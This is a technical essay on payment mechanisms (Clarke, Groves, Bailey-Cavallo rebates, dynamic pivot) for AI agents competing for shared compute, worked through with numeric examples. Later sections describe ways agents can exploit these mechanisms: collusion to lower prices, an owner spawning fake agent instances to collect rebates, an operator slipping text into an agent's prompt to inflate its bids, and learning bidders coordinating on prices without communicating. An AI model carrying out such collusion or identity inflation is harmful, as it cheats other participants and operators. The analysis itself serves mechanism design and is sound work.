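The difference comes from how much welfare the group loses when one agent departs slightly from the best outcome. In the public goods game, each unit an agent withholds reduces group welfare by the same amount. In the commons game, welfare is flat at its peak, so a small overuse barely reduces it, and the agent gains much more than the group loses. Suppose five agents use 0.1 each and one of them increases its use to 0.11. It gains 0.0039 and total welfare falls by 0.0001, so α would have to be at least 39 to deter it. If it increased its use only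 to 0.101, α would have to be at least 399.

Apt and Schäfer correctly conclude that no amount of sharing will make the agents choose the best outcome, but sharing can bring them close to it. If five agents use equal amounts in equilibrium, setting the rate given above to zero gives the following results.

| What is added to each agent's own payoff | Total use | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.833 | 0.139 |
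| 0.6 of total welfare | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| 3 times total welfare | 0.556 | 0.247 |
| 10 times total welfare | 0.519 | 0.2496 |
| The full welfare of the other agents | 0.500 | 0.250 |

A finite share is also enough if agents can only change their use in steps. For example, if each agent must use a multiple of 0.1, then using 0.1 each is an equilibrium when α is 3. More generally, Apt and Schäfer prove that the selfishness level is finite in every finite congestion game, where agents choose among facilities whose delays depend on the number of users. The result that the level can be infinite therefore matters most for resources such as bandwidth, which agents can take in very small amounts.

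The last row of the table repairs the game exactly. The other agents' welfare is (T − sᵢ)(1 − T). Added to agent i's own payoff, it gives

sᵢ(1 − T) + (T − sᵢ)(1 − T) = T(1 − T) = W.

Every agent now maximises total welfare, and at T = 1/2 none gains from changing its use. A share αW could not achieve this because it gives agent i's own payoff a total weight of 1 + α, which is always more than the weight of α on the others' payoffs. Apt and Schäfer also consider a form in which an agent weights its own payoff by 1 − δ and the others' by δ. This leads to the same conclusion, since the two weights are equal only at δ = 1/2, which corresponds to an infinite α.

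A designer who builds the agents can make total welfare each agent's reward, which is called a team reward. Groves payments have the same effect. In either case, the best outcome becomes an equilibrium but may not be the only one. For example, if all five agents each try to use the whole capacity, they all get nothing, and no agent can improve the outcome by holding back alone.

### Public goods in two designs for AI agents

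Ephrati and Rosenschein brought the Clarke tax into AI in 1991, as a replacement for negotiation between agents. Their agents vote on which state to move the world into next by reporting what each candidate state is worth to them, and the tax gives them a reason to report honestly. *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems* (Ephrati and Rosenschein, 1996) describes a setting in which designers fix the rules and every builder is then free to design its own agent, so the agents have different owners.

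In the 1991 paper's main example, three agents want to stack coloured blocks in different ways and must choose among six candidate states. If agents give a state full value when it meets their whole goal and zero otherwise, a state that suits the third agent wins, and that agent pays a tax of 3. If they instead give each state the full value of their goal minus the cost of the moves still needed to reach it, a compromise state one move away from each agent's goal wins, and nobody pays a tax.

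The chosen state is non-rival because all agents live in it and none uses it up, but the blocks and the places where they can stand are rival. Ephrati and Rosenschein handle this rivalry when they list the candidate states. They combine the agents' goals into the largest sets that can hold at the same time, and exclude any state in which, for example, one block stands in two places. No outcome of the vote can therefore give the same block to two agents. Applied to the two-slot server, this procedure would list pairs of jobs, and the reports could not add up to 28.

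The agents' labour is also rival, but the design accounts for it less completely. An agent's valuation of a state subtracts the moves still needed after that state but not the moves that lead to it. The procedure for listing candidates can discard a state if another is at least as good and takes fewer moves to reach. But when more valuable states take more moves to reach, the vote does not account for the extra moves.

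The agents also cannot simply share the tax among themselves, because that could reward misreporting. In the example with the compromise, the first agent could misreport its values so that another state wins and the other two agents pay 2 each. It would lose 1 by giving up the compromise but gain 1.33 from an equal share of the tax. Ephrati and Rosenschein propose to divide the agents into voting groups and pay each group's taxes to agents outside it. They form the groups based on which agents' goals involve the same objects, so contested resources determine who votes with whom. *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents*, a follow-up paper, mentions the further drawbacks that agents cannot keep their preferences private and that somebody has to count the votes centrally.

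A more recent design uses the public goods game to train language models to work together. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, call it MAC-SPGG, short for Multi-Agent Cooperation Sequential Public Goods Game. Three small models answer a question in turn. Each sees either only the answer just before its own or all earlier answers, and the last model's answer is the group's. If F is the score of this final answer, qᵢ the score of agent i's own answer, ℓᵢ the cost of producing it and τ a pass mark, agent i's reward is

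Rᵢ = (ρ/n)F + γ(qᵢ/τ)F − ℓᵢ,

less a penalty P if F falls below τ. The first term is an equal share of the group's success, as in the public goods game. The second is a bonus that grows with both the agent's own score and the group's. In an earlier version of the design, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025) based this bonus on the agent's own score alone.

They prove that if ρ, γ and P are large enough, the game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, which is an equilibrium in which each agent's plan remains best after any earlier moves. In it, every agent contributes and the group passes. The result is weaker than it may appear, because the proof assumes that every answer scores above zero, on the grounds that a language model always produces something, so no agent could contribute nothing. The proof also requires ρ/n to be greater than the cost of raising an answer's score by one more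 point. The last model, whose score is the group's score, therefore benefits from more effort even without the bonus. This corresponds to the case of m ≥ n in Apt and Schäfer's game, where free riding is not a problem.

In a second theorem, Liang and colleagues state that welfare rises with γ and ρ, but they define welfare as the sum of the agents' rewards, including the bonus that the designer pays. This sum goes up if the designer pays more for the same answers.

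In the experiments, the three models had 17.7 billion parameters in total. When each saw only the previous answer, the group got 95% of a set of school mathematics problems right, while the best single model, prompted with worked examples, got 92%. On a broad test of knowledge, the scores were 75% and 70%. Liang and colleagues also ran three copies of one model, Qwen3-8B, with and without the mechanism. The mechanism raised the mathematics score from 77% to 94%, but a single copy prompted with examples had reached 92%, so much of the gain may come from undoing harm caused by chaining the models. Because the whole mechanism was either on or off in this comparison, the effect of the public-goods reward can't be separated from that of training in general.

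The non-rival good in this design is the text. A model can read an earlier answer without using it up, and all models get credit for the same final answer. The rival inputs are computing time and tokens, the pieces of text that the models read and write. Liang and colleagues' method used fewer tokens per task than the other multi-agent methods they tested. They count tokens as a cost, but ℓᵢ covers only what agent i uses for its own answer.

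A long answer also gives later models more to read. If every model sees all earlier answers and each answer has the same length, a group of three reads three answers in total, and a group of ten reads 45. If each model sees only the previous answer, the totals are two and nine. The writer's reward does not account for this extra reading, apart from any effect on the final score. If the models also shared a busy GPU, each one's tokens would delay the others' work, and a bonus for better answers could encourage all of them to use more GPU time. To prevent this, ℓᵢ would have to include the delay that agent i causes the others.

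## What do Groves payments cost, and when does honesty stop paying?

The best use of the two-slot server is worth 18 to the five agents, but the Clarke payments take 12 from them. If the operator is a separate company that sells computing time, the 12 is its income and no value is lost. If the five agents own the server together, giving the money to an outsider leaves them with 6, which is less than the 11.2 they could expect from a free lottery for the slots. They would want the money back, but in a way that keeps their reports honest.

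### Returning the money

Splitting the 12 equally would give each agent 2.4, but it would also give C a reason to lie. If C reported 7.9 instead of 6, A and B would still win, each would pay 7.9, and C's share of the 15.8 would rise to 3.16. A rebate gives an agent no reason to lie if it doesn't depend on that agent's own report, because it is then part of hᵢ, which can be any function of the other agents' reports in the Groves proof.

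Bailey in 1997 and Cavallo in 2006 proposed a rebate of this kind, which Guo and colleagues analyse. For each agent, the operator works out the least revenue that any report by that agent could have produced, given the others' reports. It then pays the agent one nth of that amount, where n is the number of agents. If T is the sum of the Clarke payments, the rebate to agent i is

(1/n) · min over rᵢ′ of T(rᵢ′, r₋ᵢ).

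If A had reported zero, B's and C's jobs would have run, and B and C would each have paid 3, the value of D's job. The least the operator could collect, whatever A reports, is therefore 6, so A's rebate is 1.2. Whatever D reports, the operator collects at least 12, so D's rebate is 2.4.

| Agent | Least revenue its report could produce | Rebate | Net payoff with the rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
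| B | 6 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| C | 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| D | 12 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| E | 12 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Total | | 8.4 | 14.4 |

The rebates return 8.4 of the 12, so the group still loses 3.6. The operator never pays out more than it collects, because it pays one fifth of each of the five figures in the second column, none of which exceeds the actual revenue.

For m identical slots and n agents with one job each, each agent's rebate equals m/n times the (m + 1)th highest value among the other agents. The amount left over is m(m + 1)/n times the gap between the (m + 1)th and (m + 2)th highest values overall. On the two-slot server, 6/5 of the gap between C's value and D's is left over. Nothing would be left over if D's job were also worth 6, and only 0.36 would be left over if 45 more agents joined with jobs worth less than 3. The rebate returns nearly everything when many agents compete for a few slots.

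Guo and colleagues count one mechanism as better than another for the group if the agents together never keep less under it, whatever their valuations, and sometimes keep more. By this standard, the Bailey-Cavallo rebate is better than plain Clarke payments when agents compete for identical slots. No Groves mechanism that avoids deficits is better than the Bailey-Cavallo rebate. No such mechanism can therefore always return all the money, because one that did would be better than the rebate.

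Other rebates are also unbeaten, because each returns the most for different valuations. One of them gives each agent the second-highest value among the other agents, minus 0.6 times the highest value among them. It would return 7.2 in the server example, compared with the 8.4 above, but it returns all the payments whenever the two highest values are equal. A designer who knows roughly how values are distributed can use that knowledge to choose a rebate.

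Public projects with equal cost shares offer no such improvement over the Clarke tax. The Bailey-Cavallo rebate is always zero there, because every agent has some report that would make the total tax zero. That report is the full cost c if the others' values cover their part of the cost, and zero if they don't. In both cases, it leaves no agent able to change the decision. With unequal cost shares, some mechanisms improve on the Clarke tax, but only by sometimes paying agents instead of charging them. The equal-shares result doesn't apply to slots, where the group can keep at least some of the money collected.

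Guo and colleagues also describe a version in which one agent, chosen before the agents report, receives its whole figure from the second column instead of one fifth of it. If that agent is E, it gets 12 and the group loses nothing. If it is A, it gets 6. Choosing the agent at random, with equal chances, would return 8.4 on average, as before, but only that agent would get a rebate.

Guo and colleagues note that the agents may keep still more if the operator does not always have to choose the best outcome. For example, the operator could pick one agent at random, bar it from the server for the hour and give it everything the other four pay. Reports stay honest because the barred agent's report has no effect and the other four face ordinary Clarke payments. The server runs the wrong jobs if the operator bars A or B, so expected welfare drops from 18 to 16.8, but the agents keep all of it because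 no money leaves the group. With the present values, that is 2.4 more than they keep with the Bailey-Cavallo rebate.

### Collusion and copies

A truthful mechanism does not protect the operator from agents that coordinate their lies. Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) point this out for the Clarke payments in their own market in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*.

On the two-slot server, C's job does not run, but C's report sets the price per slot. If C withdraws, that price falls from 6 to 3, the value of D's job, and A and B save 6 in total. They can offer C part of that saving, and C loses nothing by accepting. The best two jobs still run, so only the operator loses, with its revenue falling from 12 to 6.

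If the operator pays Bailey-Cavallo rebates, the same agreement becomes less profitable but also hurts agents outside it. Suppose C stays registered and reports zero. A and B then gain 2.2 each instead of 3, because their own rebates shrink. D's rebate falls from 2.4 to 0.4, and E's from 2.4 to 1.2.

A and B could also pose as one owner with two jobs. Without that owner, C's and D's jobs, worth 9 together, would run, so the pair would pay 9 instead of 12. Vickrey objected to this discount for large buyers.

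The opposite trick is to pose as several agents, which economists call false-name bidding. Suppose E registers a fake sixth agent whose job is worth nothing. The operator divides by six, so E and the fake agent each get a rebate of 2/6 of 6, or 2. E's total rebate rises from 2.4 to 4. A, B and C lose 0.2 each, D loses 0.4, and the remaining 0.6 of E's gain comes from money that would have left the group.

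More copies bring in more money.

| Fake identities that E adds | E's total rebate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 7.20 |
| 95 | 11.52 |

With enough copies, E collects nearly all of the 12 for a job that never runs. E could also use a single copy to raise the price by having it report 7.9. The copy would lose the auction, and E's total rebate would be 4.63. The rebate doesn't depend on E's own report, but it does depend on the copy's, which E controls.

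The owner of an AI agent can start a second instance at almost no cost and have each instance submit its own report, whereas a person who wants a second identity usually needs another name, another account and perhaps another company. A rebate that depends on the number of agents is therefore much easier to exploit when the agents are programs. A registration fee would reduce the gain from extra instances, but it would also drive away honest owners of small jobs such as E's.

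Under Clarke payments without a rebate, an agent can't gain by registering under several names as long as each job needs one slot. Agent F, which had two jobs worth 12 each, paid 18 for both slots. If F registered each job under a separate name, each name would pay 10 for displacing A's job, and F would pay 20 in total.

This protection can disappear when some jobs need several slots. Suppose only two owners, G and H, have work in a quiet hour. G has one job that needs both slots and is worth 12. H has two one-slot jobs worth 4 each. With honest reports, G's job runs and G pays 8. But if H registers its jobs under two names and reports 12 for each, both of them run. If one name were removed, the remaining participants could still get at most 12 in reported value, which is what they already get with both names present. Each name therefore pays nothing, and welfare falls from 12 to 8.

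If the operator knew that both names belonged to H, it would charge H 12 for the two slots, and H would lose 4 by lying. So the operator has to know which agents share an owner. It also has to detect separate owners who pose as one, or else A and B can claim their discount.

### When the operator finds only a good allocation

The Groves proof requires the operator to find the best outcome. This is easy with two slots and five jobs, but in large allocation problems operators often have to use shortcuts. An agent may then gain by lying, because a false report can lead to an outcome that the shortcut would miss with honest reports.

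Suppose G joins A to E in the busy hour with its job, which needs both slots and is worth 12. The operator uses a greedy rule, which goes through the jobs from highest to lowest reported value and admits each one that still fits. With honest reports, the rule admits G's job first, which fills the server. Welfare is 12, although A's and B's jobs together would be worth 18.

A gets nothing if it is honest. If it reports 13, the greedy rule admits A's job first, which leaves no room for G's, and then admits B's. Under the Clarke formula, A pays the total value the greedy rule would have achieved without it, 12, minus B's 8. A therefore pays 4 for a slot worth 10 to it and gains 6 by lying.

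A's gain of 6 equals the rise in welfare from 12 to 18, because Groves payments still tie A's payoff to the group's welfare. A gains from lying only because the lie corrects the operator's mistake. But honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. If B reports 13, the operator admits B's job and then A's even when A is honest, so A has no need to lie. A's best report therefore depends on what it expects B to report, and a truthful mechanism is meant to spare agents that guesswork.

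Lovén and colleagues measured this effect in simulated markets for AI services. In their model, a request for a service uses capacity on every machine the service depends on, from local devices to cloud servers. Whether the greedy rule finds the best allocation depends on how these dependencies overlap. Each machine has a set of final services that rely on it. If, for every pair of these sets, the two are disjoint or one contains the other, the possible allocations form a structure called a polymatroid. A theorem by Jack Edmonds then guarantees that the greedy rule finds the best allocation when each request needs one unit.

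They compared three networks, each with eight machines and services and the same capacities:

- In a tree, the sets are disjoint or nested.
- In a fan, every final service relies on all the other machines, so the sets coincide.
- The crossing network is the tree with one extra dependency, so that one service relies on two machines whose sets overlap without either containing the other. A request for that service uses capacity at both, much as G's job uses both slots.

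At high load, the greedy rule missed the best allocation in 14.7% of rounds on the crossing network and in none on the other two. Even in the worst of 2,000 rounds, the greedy allocation reached 95.3% of the best possible welfare.

Lovén and colleagues tested honesty under Clarke payments by searching a list of false reports for the most profitable one, using true valuations to calculate each agent's gain. They tested each network at 20 levels of competition, varying the number of agents from 8 to 90 and capacity from a tenth of normal to normal. On the tree and the fan, the largest gain was within rounding error. On the crossing network, agents could gain by lying at 13 of the 20 levels, the same 13 at which the greedy rule made mistakes.

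With 90 agents and full capacity on the crossing network, the gain from lying averaged 0.151 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.245), and the largest gain was 0.364. In the study's main runs on that network at high load, a served request was worth about 0.64 on average after delay costs, so small allocation errors created a substantial incentive to lie. The search may have missed better lies because it tried only those on its list. It may also overstate what a real agent would gain, since it tried every report on the list and kept the best, whereas a real agent has to choose a report without knowing the others'.

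On any network, including the crossing one, no agent can gain by lying under Clarke payments if the operator computes the exact optimum. Lovén and colleagues did so as a benchmark in these small simulations. But for arbitrary dependencies, computing the optimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

Their own remedy is to offer agents simpler choices. An intermediary reserves capacity on the overlapping machines and sells it as a single service, so the greedy rule finds the best allocation of whatever is on offer. On the crossing network, this cut the share of missed optima from 14.7% to zero, but it also cut admitted requests by about 18 per round, from about 92. The operator gives up some capacity in return for allocations it can compute exactly and, with Clarke payments, honest reports.

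An exact structure does not make honesty the best strategy without the right payments. The study also tested a market that adjusted prices in 15 steps and then served the agents with the highest reported surplus. Even on the tree, agents in that market could gain by lying at 12 of the 20 levels, most often by reporting 10 to 30% more than their true values. At a tenth of normal capacity, an agent could profit by lying in 94% of the runs on the tree.

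### When one agent's knowledge changes another's valuation

Groves payments depend on the assumption of private values, which fails on a shared server if B's job needs the output of A's job and only A knows how likely that job is to finish.

*Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* (Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings, 2015) gives a small example in which Groves payments reward a lie. Two agents, P and Q, can deliver a package. Delivery is worth 1 to Q and nothing to P. Either P carries the package over the first part of the route and Q over the second, or Q carries it all the way. Q always succeeds on the second part but completes the whole route only half the time. P always fails on the first part, and only P knows this.

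With honest reports, the operator sends Q alone, and expected welfare is 0.5. Under the simplest Groves payments, with hᵢ set to zero, P then receives Q's reported value of 0.5. If P falsely claims an 80% success rate, the operator chooses the shared delivery, calculates Q's value as 0.8 and pays P that amount. P gains 0.3 from the false claim, even though the package never arrives. Subtracting a Clarke term would not remove this gain, because it would reduce P's payoffs from honest and false reports equally.

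In the Groves proof, P can affect the others' reported welfare only through the outcome. Here P's report about itself is also used to calculate Q's value, so P can increase the payment it receives by making Q's prospects look better than they are.

The operator can fix this by delaying the payments until the agents have attempted their tasks, then calculating the others' welfare from who succeeded and who failed. The operator subtracts the Clarke term of 0.5, which is what Q could expect without P, so an honest P gets zero on average. If P lies and the delivery fails, P receives nothing for Q's value and pays 0.5.

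Zhao and colleagues prove exactly when this works. Every agent's valuation must be multilinear in the probabilities of success. This means that if pⱼ is the probability that agent j succeeds, agent i's valuation satisfies

vᵢ(p) = pⱼ · vᵢ(if j succeeds) + (1 − pⱼ) · vᵢ(if j fails)

for every j, with all other probabilities held fixed. Agents must, in other words, care only about the average result and not about the risk. A company that would pay extra to avoid even a small chance of failure would violate the condition.

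The repaired mechanism is also weaker than a truthful one, because honesty is best for an agent only if the others are honest too. Suppose P would succeed 80% of the time, but Q falsely claims a 90% chance of success when it goes alone. If P is honest, the operator sends Q alone. P then receives 0.5 on average, based on Q's true success rate, and pays a Clarke term of 0.9, for a loss of 0.4. If P instead claims certain success, the operator chooses the shared delivery and P's loss shrinks to 0.1, so P does better by lying too.

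Agents may also know different things about a fact that affects all of them. Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, prove that payments based only on reports can then fail, even in a simple case. For example, two agents might have to choose how much memory x to reserve on a shared machine. Agent i's payoff is −(x − θᵢ − ω)², where ω is the coming load, which affects both agents, and θᵢ is how much memory agent i wants beyond that load. Each agent knows its own θᵢ and has a private signal about ω. The best choice is the average of θ₁ and θ₂ plus the best estimate of ω from both signals.

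An agent that wants more memory than the other can exaggerate either its preference or the coming load, so the payments must deter both lies. The proof is based on how agent 1's payment changes with its signal.

1. If only preferences were private, agent 1 would need Groves payments. The change in its payment when its signal changes could then not depend on θ₁.
2. If only signals were private, agent 1 would need a charge for raising the estimate of ω. That charge would have to be proportional to θ₁ − θ₂, because this gap determines how much agent 1 gains by exaggerating.
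3. When both are private, the payment has to satisfy both conditions, but the change cannot both depend on θ₁ and not depend on it.

Bergemann and colleagues also solve the problem by waiting for evidence. After making the choice, the operator obtains an estimate ω̂ of the state ω, for example from the machine's usage log. It then pays each agent the others' payoffs, calculated from ω̂ and their reported preferences, plus a term that the agent cannot influence. If ω̂ is exact, honesty is best for each agent as long as the others are honest. The same is true if ω̂ is right on average and payoffs are linear in ω. Otherwise, under some technical conditions, the gain from lying shrinks towards zero as the estimate improves.

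Operators of computing systems can often use both repairs, because they usually record which jobs finished and how busy the machines were. Neither repair works if the operator never learns the relevant fact, such as whether a dataset that C checked contained errors.

### Preferences that change with the prompt

A language model may rank the same outcomes differently under different prompts. Dongxin Guo (2026) claims in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* that Groves payments must therefore fail for such agents. The theorem is that with two or more such agents, some assignment of prompts makes the mechanism no longer truthful for at least one of them. (Mingyu Guo, first author of the work on rebates, is a different researcher.)

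The proof considers an agent that prefers outcome a to outcome a′ under its actual prompt π, by an amount D, but prefers a′ under another prompt π′. The other agents' reports are such that the operator chooses a if this agent reports its valuation under π, and a′ if it reports its valuation under π′. Let α be the others' total value for a minus their total value for a′. The thesis writes the agent's charge as

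p₁ = Σⱼ≠₁ vⱼ(f(v)) − Σⱼ≠₁ vⱼ(f(v₋₁)),

where f(v₋₁) is the outcome without the agent. If the agent reports as though its prompt were π′, it loses D because it gets the worse outcome, but its charge falls by α. The proof then picks valuations for the others that make α larger than D, so the lie pays.

This formula has the wrong sign because it subtracts the two terms of the Clarke payment in the wrong order. On the two-slot server, the thesis's formula charges A 8 − 14 = −6, so the operator would pay A for displacing C's job. C could report 100, take B's slot and receive 8 on top of a slot worth 6 to it. The formula therefore gives any agent a reason to lie, even one whose preferences never change.

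With the correct sign, the lie changes the agent's payoff by −(D + α). D + α is the difference in total welfare between a and a′, which cannot be negative because the operator chose a as the best outcome when the agent was honest. The agent therefore never gains from the lie, and the theorem is wrong for Clarke payments. The original Groves proof already covers this case, because the agent has only one valuation when it reports, the one under π, and its valuation under π′ is one of many false reports it could make.

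Another reply to the claim is that the valuation that counts is the owner's. The owner gets the finished job and pays for it, however the prompt is worded. Suppose C's owner values its job at 6, but a prompt that stresses a deadline leads the agent to report 9. C's job then displaces B's, and C's owner pays 8 for something worth 6. If a prompt that stresses thrift leads A's agent to report 5, A's owner loses a slot that would have left it 4 better off. Groves payments therefore give both owners a reason to write prompts that produce accurate reports.

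This reply works when the owner has a settled valuation and controls the prompt. It also covers the thesis's main example, in which an institution, its regulators and its auditors use the same model and want different interpretations of the rules, because each is an agent with its own valuation and the model is a tool they share.

But an agent with a reason to report accurately may still misreport. When C's agent reports 9, the server runs A's and C's jobs, and welfare falls from 18 to 16. The payments make C's owner bear this loss of 2 but cannot prevent it. Owners can correct an agent's prompt after such losses only if they notice them, which is harder when the agent makes thousands of small purchases.

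The reply also fails if someone else can write to an agent's prompt. An operator that slipped text into C's instructions to raise C's report to 7.9 would collect 15.8 instead of 12. C would lose nothing, so its owner might never notice. Truthfulness concerns only what an agent gains from its own report, so it doesn't protect against tampering with another agent's report.

In the hardest case, the owner has no valuation apart from what the model reports. A company may tell an agent to buy whatever computing time seems worthwhile and never form its own view of what a job is worth. If the model reports 5 under one prompt and 9 under another, neither report is the honest one. Welfare is also undefined, because it is a sum of valuations. Any mechanism that aims to maximize welfare has this problem, whether or not it uses Groves payments.

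Guo proposes replacing Groves payments with obviously strategy-proof mechanisms. At every decision in such a mechanism, the worst result of acting honestly is at least as good as the best result of deviating, so an agent can see that honesty is best without thinking through many hypothetical cases. Guo's thesis estimates how often language models would fail to act on this, mainly from how often they failed to choose the best move in 500 short games. The estimates range from 12.7% for Claude 3 Opus to 22.0% for Mixtral 8x22B, both 2024 models that newer ones have since overtaken. The guarantee also requires that prompts shift valuations only slightly compared with what is at stake in each decision, so it largely excludes the preference reversals that the thesis uses to argue against Groves payments.

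Simpler decisions can still help an agent that doesn't understand why honesty is best under a sealed payment rule. On the two-slot server, the operator could raise the price from zero and let agents drop out. E would leave at 1, D at 3 and C at 6, and A and B would get the slots for 6 each, as with Clarke payments. At each step, an agent only has to decide whether its job is worth more than the current price. But if a prompt has convinced C's agent that the job is worth 9, it will stay in until B leaves at 8, and its owner will lose the same 2 as before.

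## What changes when use is repeated, or when there is no money?

On the two-slot server, a job that misses its hour is worth nothing. Many other jobs can wait, and an agent that goes ahead of them delays them instead of taking their slot. Some resources, such as stored energy, last from one day to the next, so an agent that uses them today leaves less for tomorrow. Clarke payments extend to both cases, but the operator may have to forecast what agents will lose later. If the agents have no money, the operator can give them credits to spend, but it then has to accept guarantees other than the highest welfare.

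### Paying for delay in a queue

Suppose three jobs arrive together at a server that runs one job at a time, and each takes an hour. Waiting costs their owners 5, 3 and 1 per hour. Swapping two neighbouring jobs moves an hour of waiting from one owner to the other, so the job with the higher waiting cost should go first. In the best order, the owner with cost 3 waits one hour and the owner with cost 1 waits two, for a total cost of 3 + 2 = 5.

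Each owner's Clarke payment is the waiting cost that its job adds for the others.

| Cost per hour of waiting | Others' waiting cost with this job | Others' waiting cost without it | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The first job delays the other two by an hour each, which costs them 3 + 1 = 4. The second job delays only the third, which costs it 1, and the third job delays nobody.

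The owner of the second job could move to the front by reporting a cost of 6. That would save the owner an hour of waiting, worth 3, but raise its charge from 1 to 6. The owner of the first job could cut its charge from 4 to 1 by reporting a cost of 2, but it would then wait an hour, which costs it 5.

If jobs differ in length, the operator should rank them by waiting cost divided by length. If the job with a waiting cost of 5 takes two hours, its ratio is 2.5, so the job with a cost of 3 now goes first and pays 6 for delaying the other two by an hour each. The long job pays 2 for delaying the last job by two hours.

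Later arrivals make the charges harder to calculate. In the original queue, suppose a fourth job, with a waiting cost of 4, arrives just as the first job ends. It goes ahead of the two jobs still waiting. Without the first job, the job with a cost of 3 would not have waited, but now it waits two hours. The last job waits three hours instead of two. The first job has therefore cost the others 7 rather than 4. An operator that charges at the start can't know whether a fourth job will arrive, but if it puts the chance at one half, it can charge the expected loss of 5.50.

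### Paying for what others lose later

Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki turned this idea into a general rule in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (2010). It covers agents that receive new private information over time. In each period, the mechanism works as follows:

1. Each agent reports what it currently knows about its own valuations, present and future.
2. The operator makes the choice with the highest expected welfare over this period and all later ones.
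3. Each agent pays the expected welfare that the others lose, now and later, because it takes part in this period.

To write the charge as a formula, let s be the current state, which includes how much of the resource is left and what each agent knows. Let a be the operator's choice and s′ the next state. V₋ᵢ(s) is the highest expected welfare that the others could reach from state s onwards if agent i were absent. If all agents are honest, agent i pays

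pᵢ = V₋ᵢ(s) − [Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a) + E V₋ᵢ(s′)].

The term in brackets is what the other agents get today plus the most they could expect from tomorrow onwards if agent i were absent, given today's choice.

Suppose a machine has energy left for one job. Today's user values it at 9, and the operator expects a user tomorrow who will value it at 7. The operator runs today's job, so tomorrow's user loses the 7 they would have got. Today's user therefore pays 7 and gains 2.

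If tomorrow's user has a 50% chance of turning up, the expected loss is 3.50, and so is the charge. If a second user today values the energy at 6, the charge rises to 6, because serving that user would then be the best option for the others.

If today's user valued the energy at only 5, the operator would save it. A future user already registered today would pay 5 for the reservation, because reserving the energy displaces today's job. A user who first appears tomorrow would pay nothing, because by then using the energy displaces nobody.

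The proof that honesty is best resembles the one for a single period. Let V(s) be the highest expected welfare from state s onwards with every agent present. If all agents are honest from tomorrow on, agent i can expect a future payoff of V(s′) − V₋ᵢ(s′), which is what its presence adds to welfare. Adding today's value and subtracting today's charge gives

vᵢ(a) − pᵢ + E[V(s′) − V₋ᵢ(s′)] = W(a) + E V(s′) − V₋ᵢ(s).

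Agent i's report cannot change the last term, and the operator already maximises the other two, so a lie cannot help.

Unlike in a single period, honesty is best for an agent only if the others are honest too. If another agent would respond to an honest report today by lying tomorrow, misleading that agent may be the better choice. The operator also needs good forecasts of arrivals and changes in valuations, and enough computing power to compare long plans.

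### When the agents are still learning

Ng and colleagues apply Clarke payments to agents that learn how their environment works as they act in it. At every step, each agent submits a value for every possible joint action. The operator carries out the joint action with the highest total and charges each agent a Clarke payment for that step alone. This payment is based on removing the agent for only one step, whereas Bergemann and Välimäki compare the outcome with a future in which the agent is absent from then on. Each agent therefore has to account for the future in the values it submits, which are its expected rewards from that step on minus the charges it expects to pay later.

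In the paper's example, a factory can make one unit of a product in each of two steps, and each unit spoils by the next step. Two agents, which value a unit at 100 and 80, are already there. A third, which values a unit at 60, can't arrive until the second step. Whichever of the first two waits will have to pay 60 to outbid the third. The agent that values a unit at 80 therefore submits 80 for going first and 80 − 60 = 20 for going second. The agent that values it at 100 submits 100 and 40. Both orders have a total submitted value of 120 (100 + 20 or 80 + 40), so the operator picks one at random.

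If the agent with a value of 100 goes first, the other submits 20 for that order instead of the 80 it would submit for going first. The first agent pays the difference of 60, and the second pays 60 at the next step. The charges are the same if the order is reversed. If the agents left out later charges, whoever went first would pay nothing, and the agent with a value of 80 could go first by reporting 81.

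Ng and colleagues prove that honesty is an agent's best strategy if the other agents are honest and every agent knows exactly how the environment works. Real agents rarely know this, so the paper proposes that each agent learn from experience how the environment responds to joint actions and what charges follow. The charges carry information about the other agents' preferences and strategies. An agent keeps many candidate models, gives more weight to those that have predicted well, uses them to simulate possible futures, and submits the resulting values to the operator. Learning makes the scheme usable, but the honesty proof doesn't cover the learning period. Ng and colleagues cite earlier work in which truthfulness was harder to achieve, even in the long run, when agents had to learn their own valuations.

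How much the central party must know depends on who does the learning. In the basic scheme, it needs only the submitted values and the power to carry out its choice and collect the charges. Ng and colleagues also describe a version in which the central party learns by observing the state of the environment and receiving the agents' reports of their rewards. To set an agent's charge, it must estimate how well the others would have done without that agent, which it never observes. It therefore explores first, then uses the data to simulate those outcomes. Its total loss compared with a fully informed mechanism grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3) over T episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks as T grows. That result requires a linear model of the environment, and all agents seem to need the same planning horizon.

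All these schemes work only if agents cannot ignore the operator. Ng and colleagues concede that nobody can enforce the payments on powerful agents outside a purpose-built platform.

Repetition also gives agents time to learn how to lower prices together. Ng and colleagues simulated two oil refineries that bid for 15,000 pollution permits in five batches, with a second-price auction for each batch. If each refinery bids the full profit it could make from the next batch, a permit costs about $750 on average. When the refineries instead learned by trial and error to raise their own profits, the average price fell to about $100. When they were rewarded for their joint profit, the price fell to zero, because the winner pays the loser's bid and the loser of each batch bid nothing. The refineries saw only how many permits each held and never exchanged messages.

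The bidders with a joint reward coordinated, as that reward encouraged, but notably did so without communicating. The low price in the other case need not be a sign of collusion. A refinery that loses an early batch may find later ones cheaper, because the rival that won it has less use for more permits. Separate second-price auctions therefore give even a bidder acting alone a reason to bid less early on.

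### Compensating each agent directly

*A Collusion-Proof Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Endre Csóka and colleagues, 2023) describes the guaranteed utility mechanism, which protects honest agents even if all the others collude. Agents pay one another instead of the operator. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism for a single item. The operator starts with the payoff each agent can expect before anyone reports, then takes the reports one by one. If a report lowers another agent's expected payoff, the reporting agent pays that agent the difference, and if it raises the payoff, that agent pays the reporting agent the difference.

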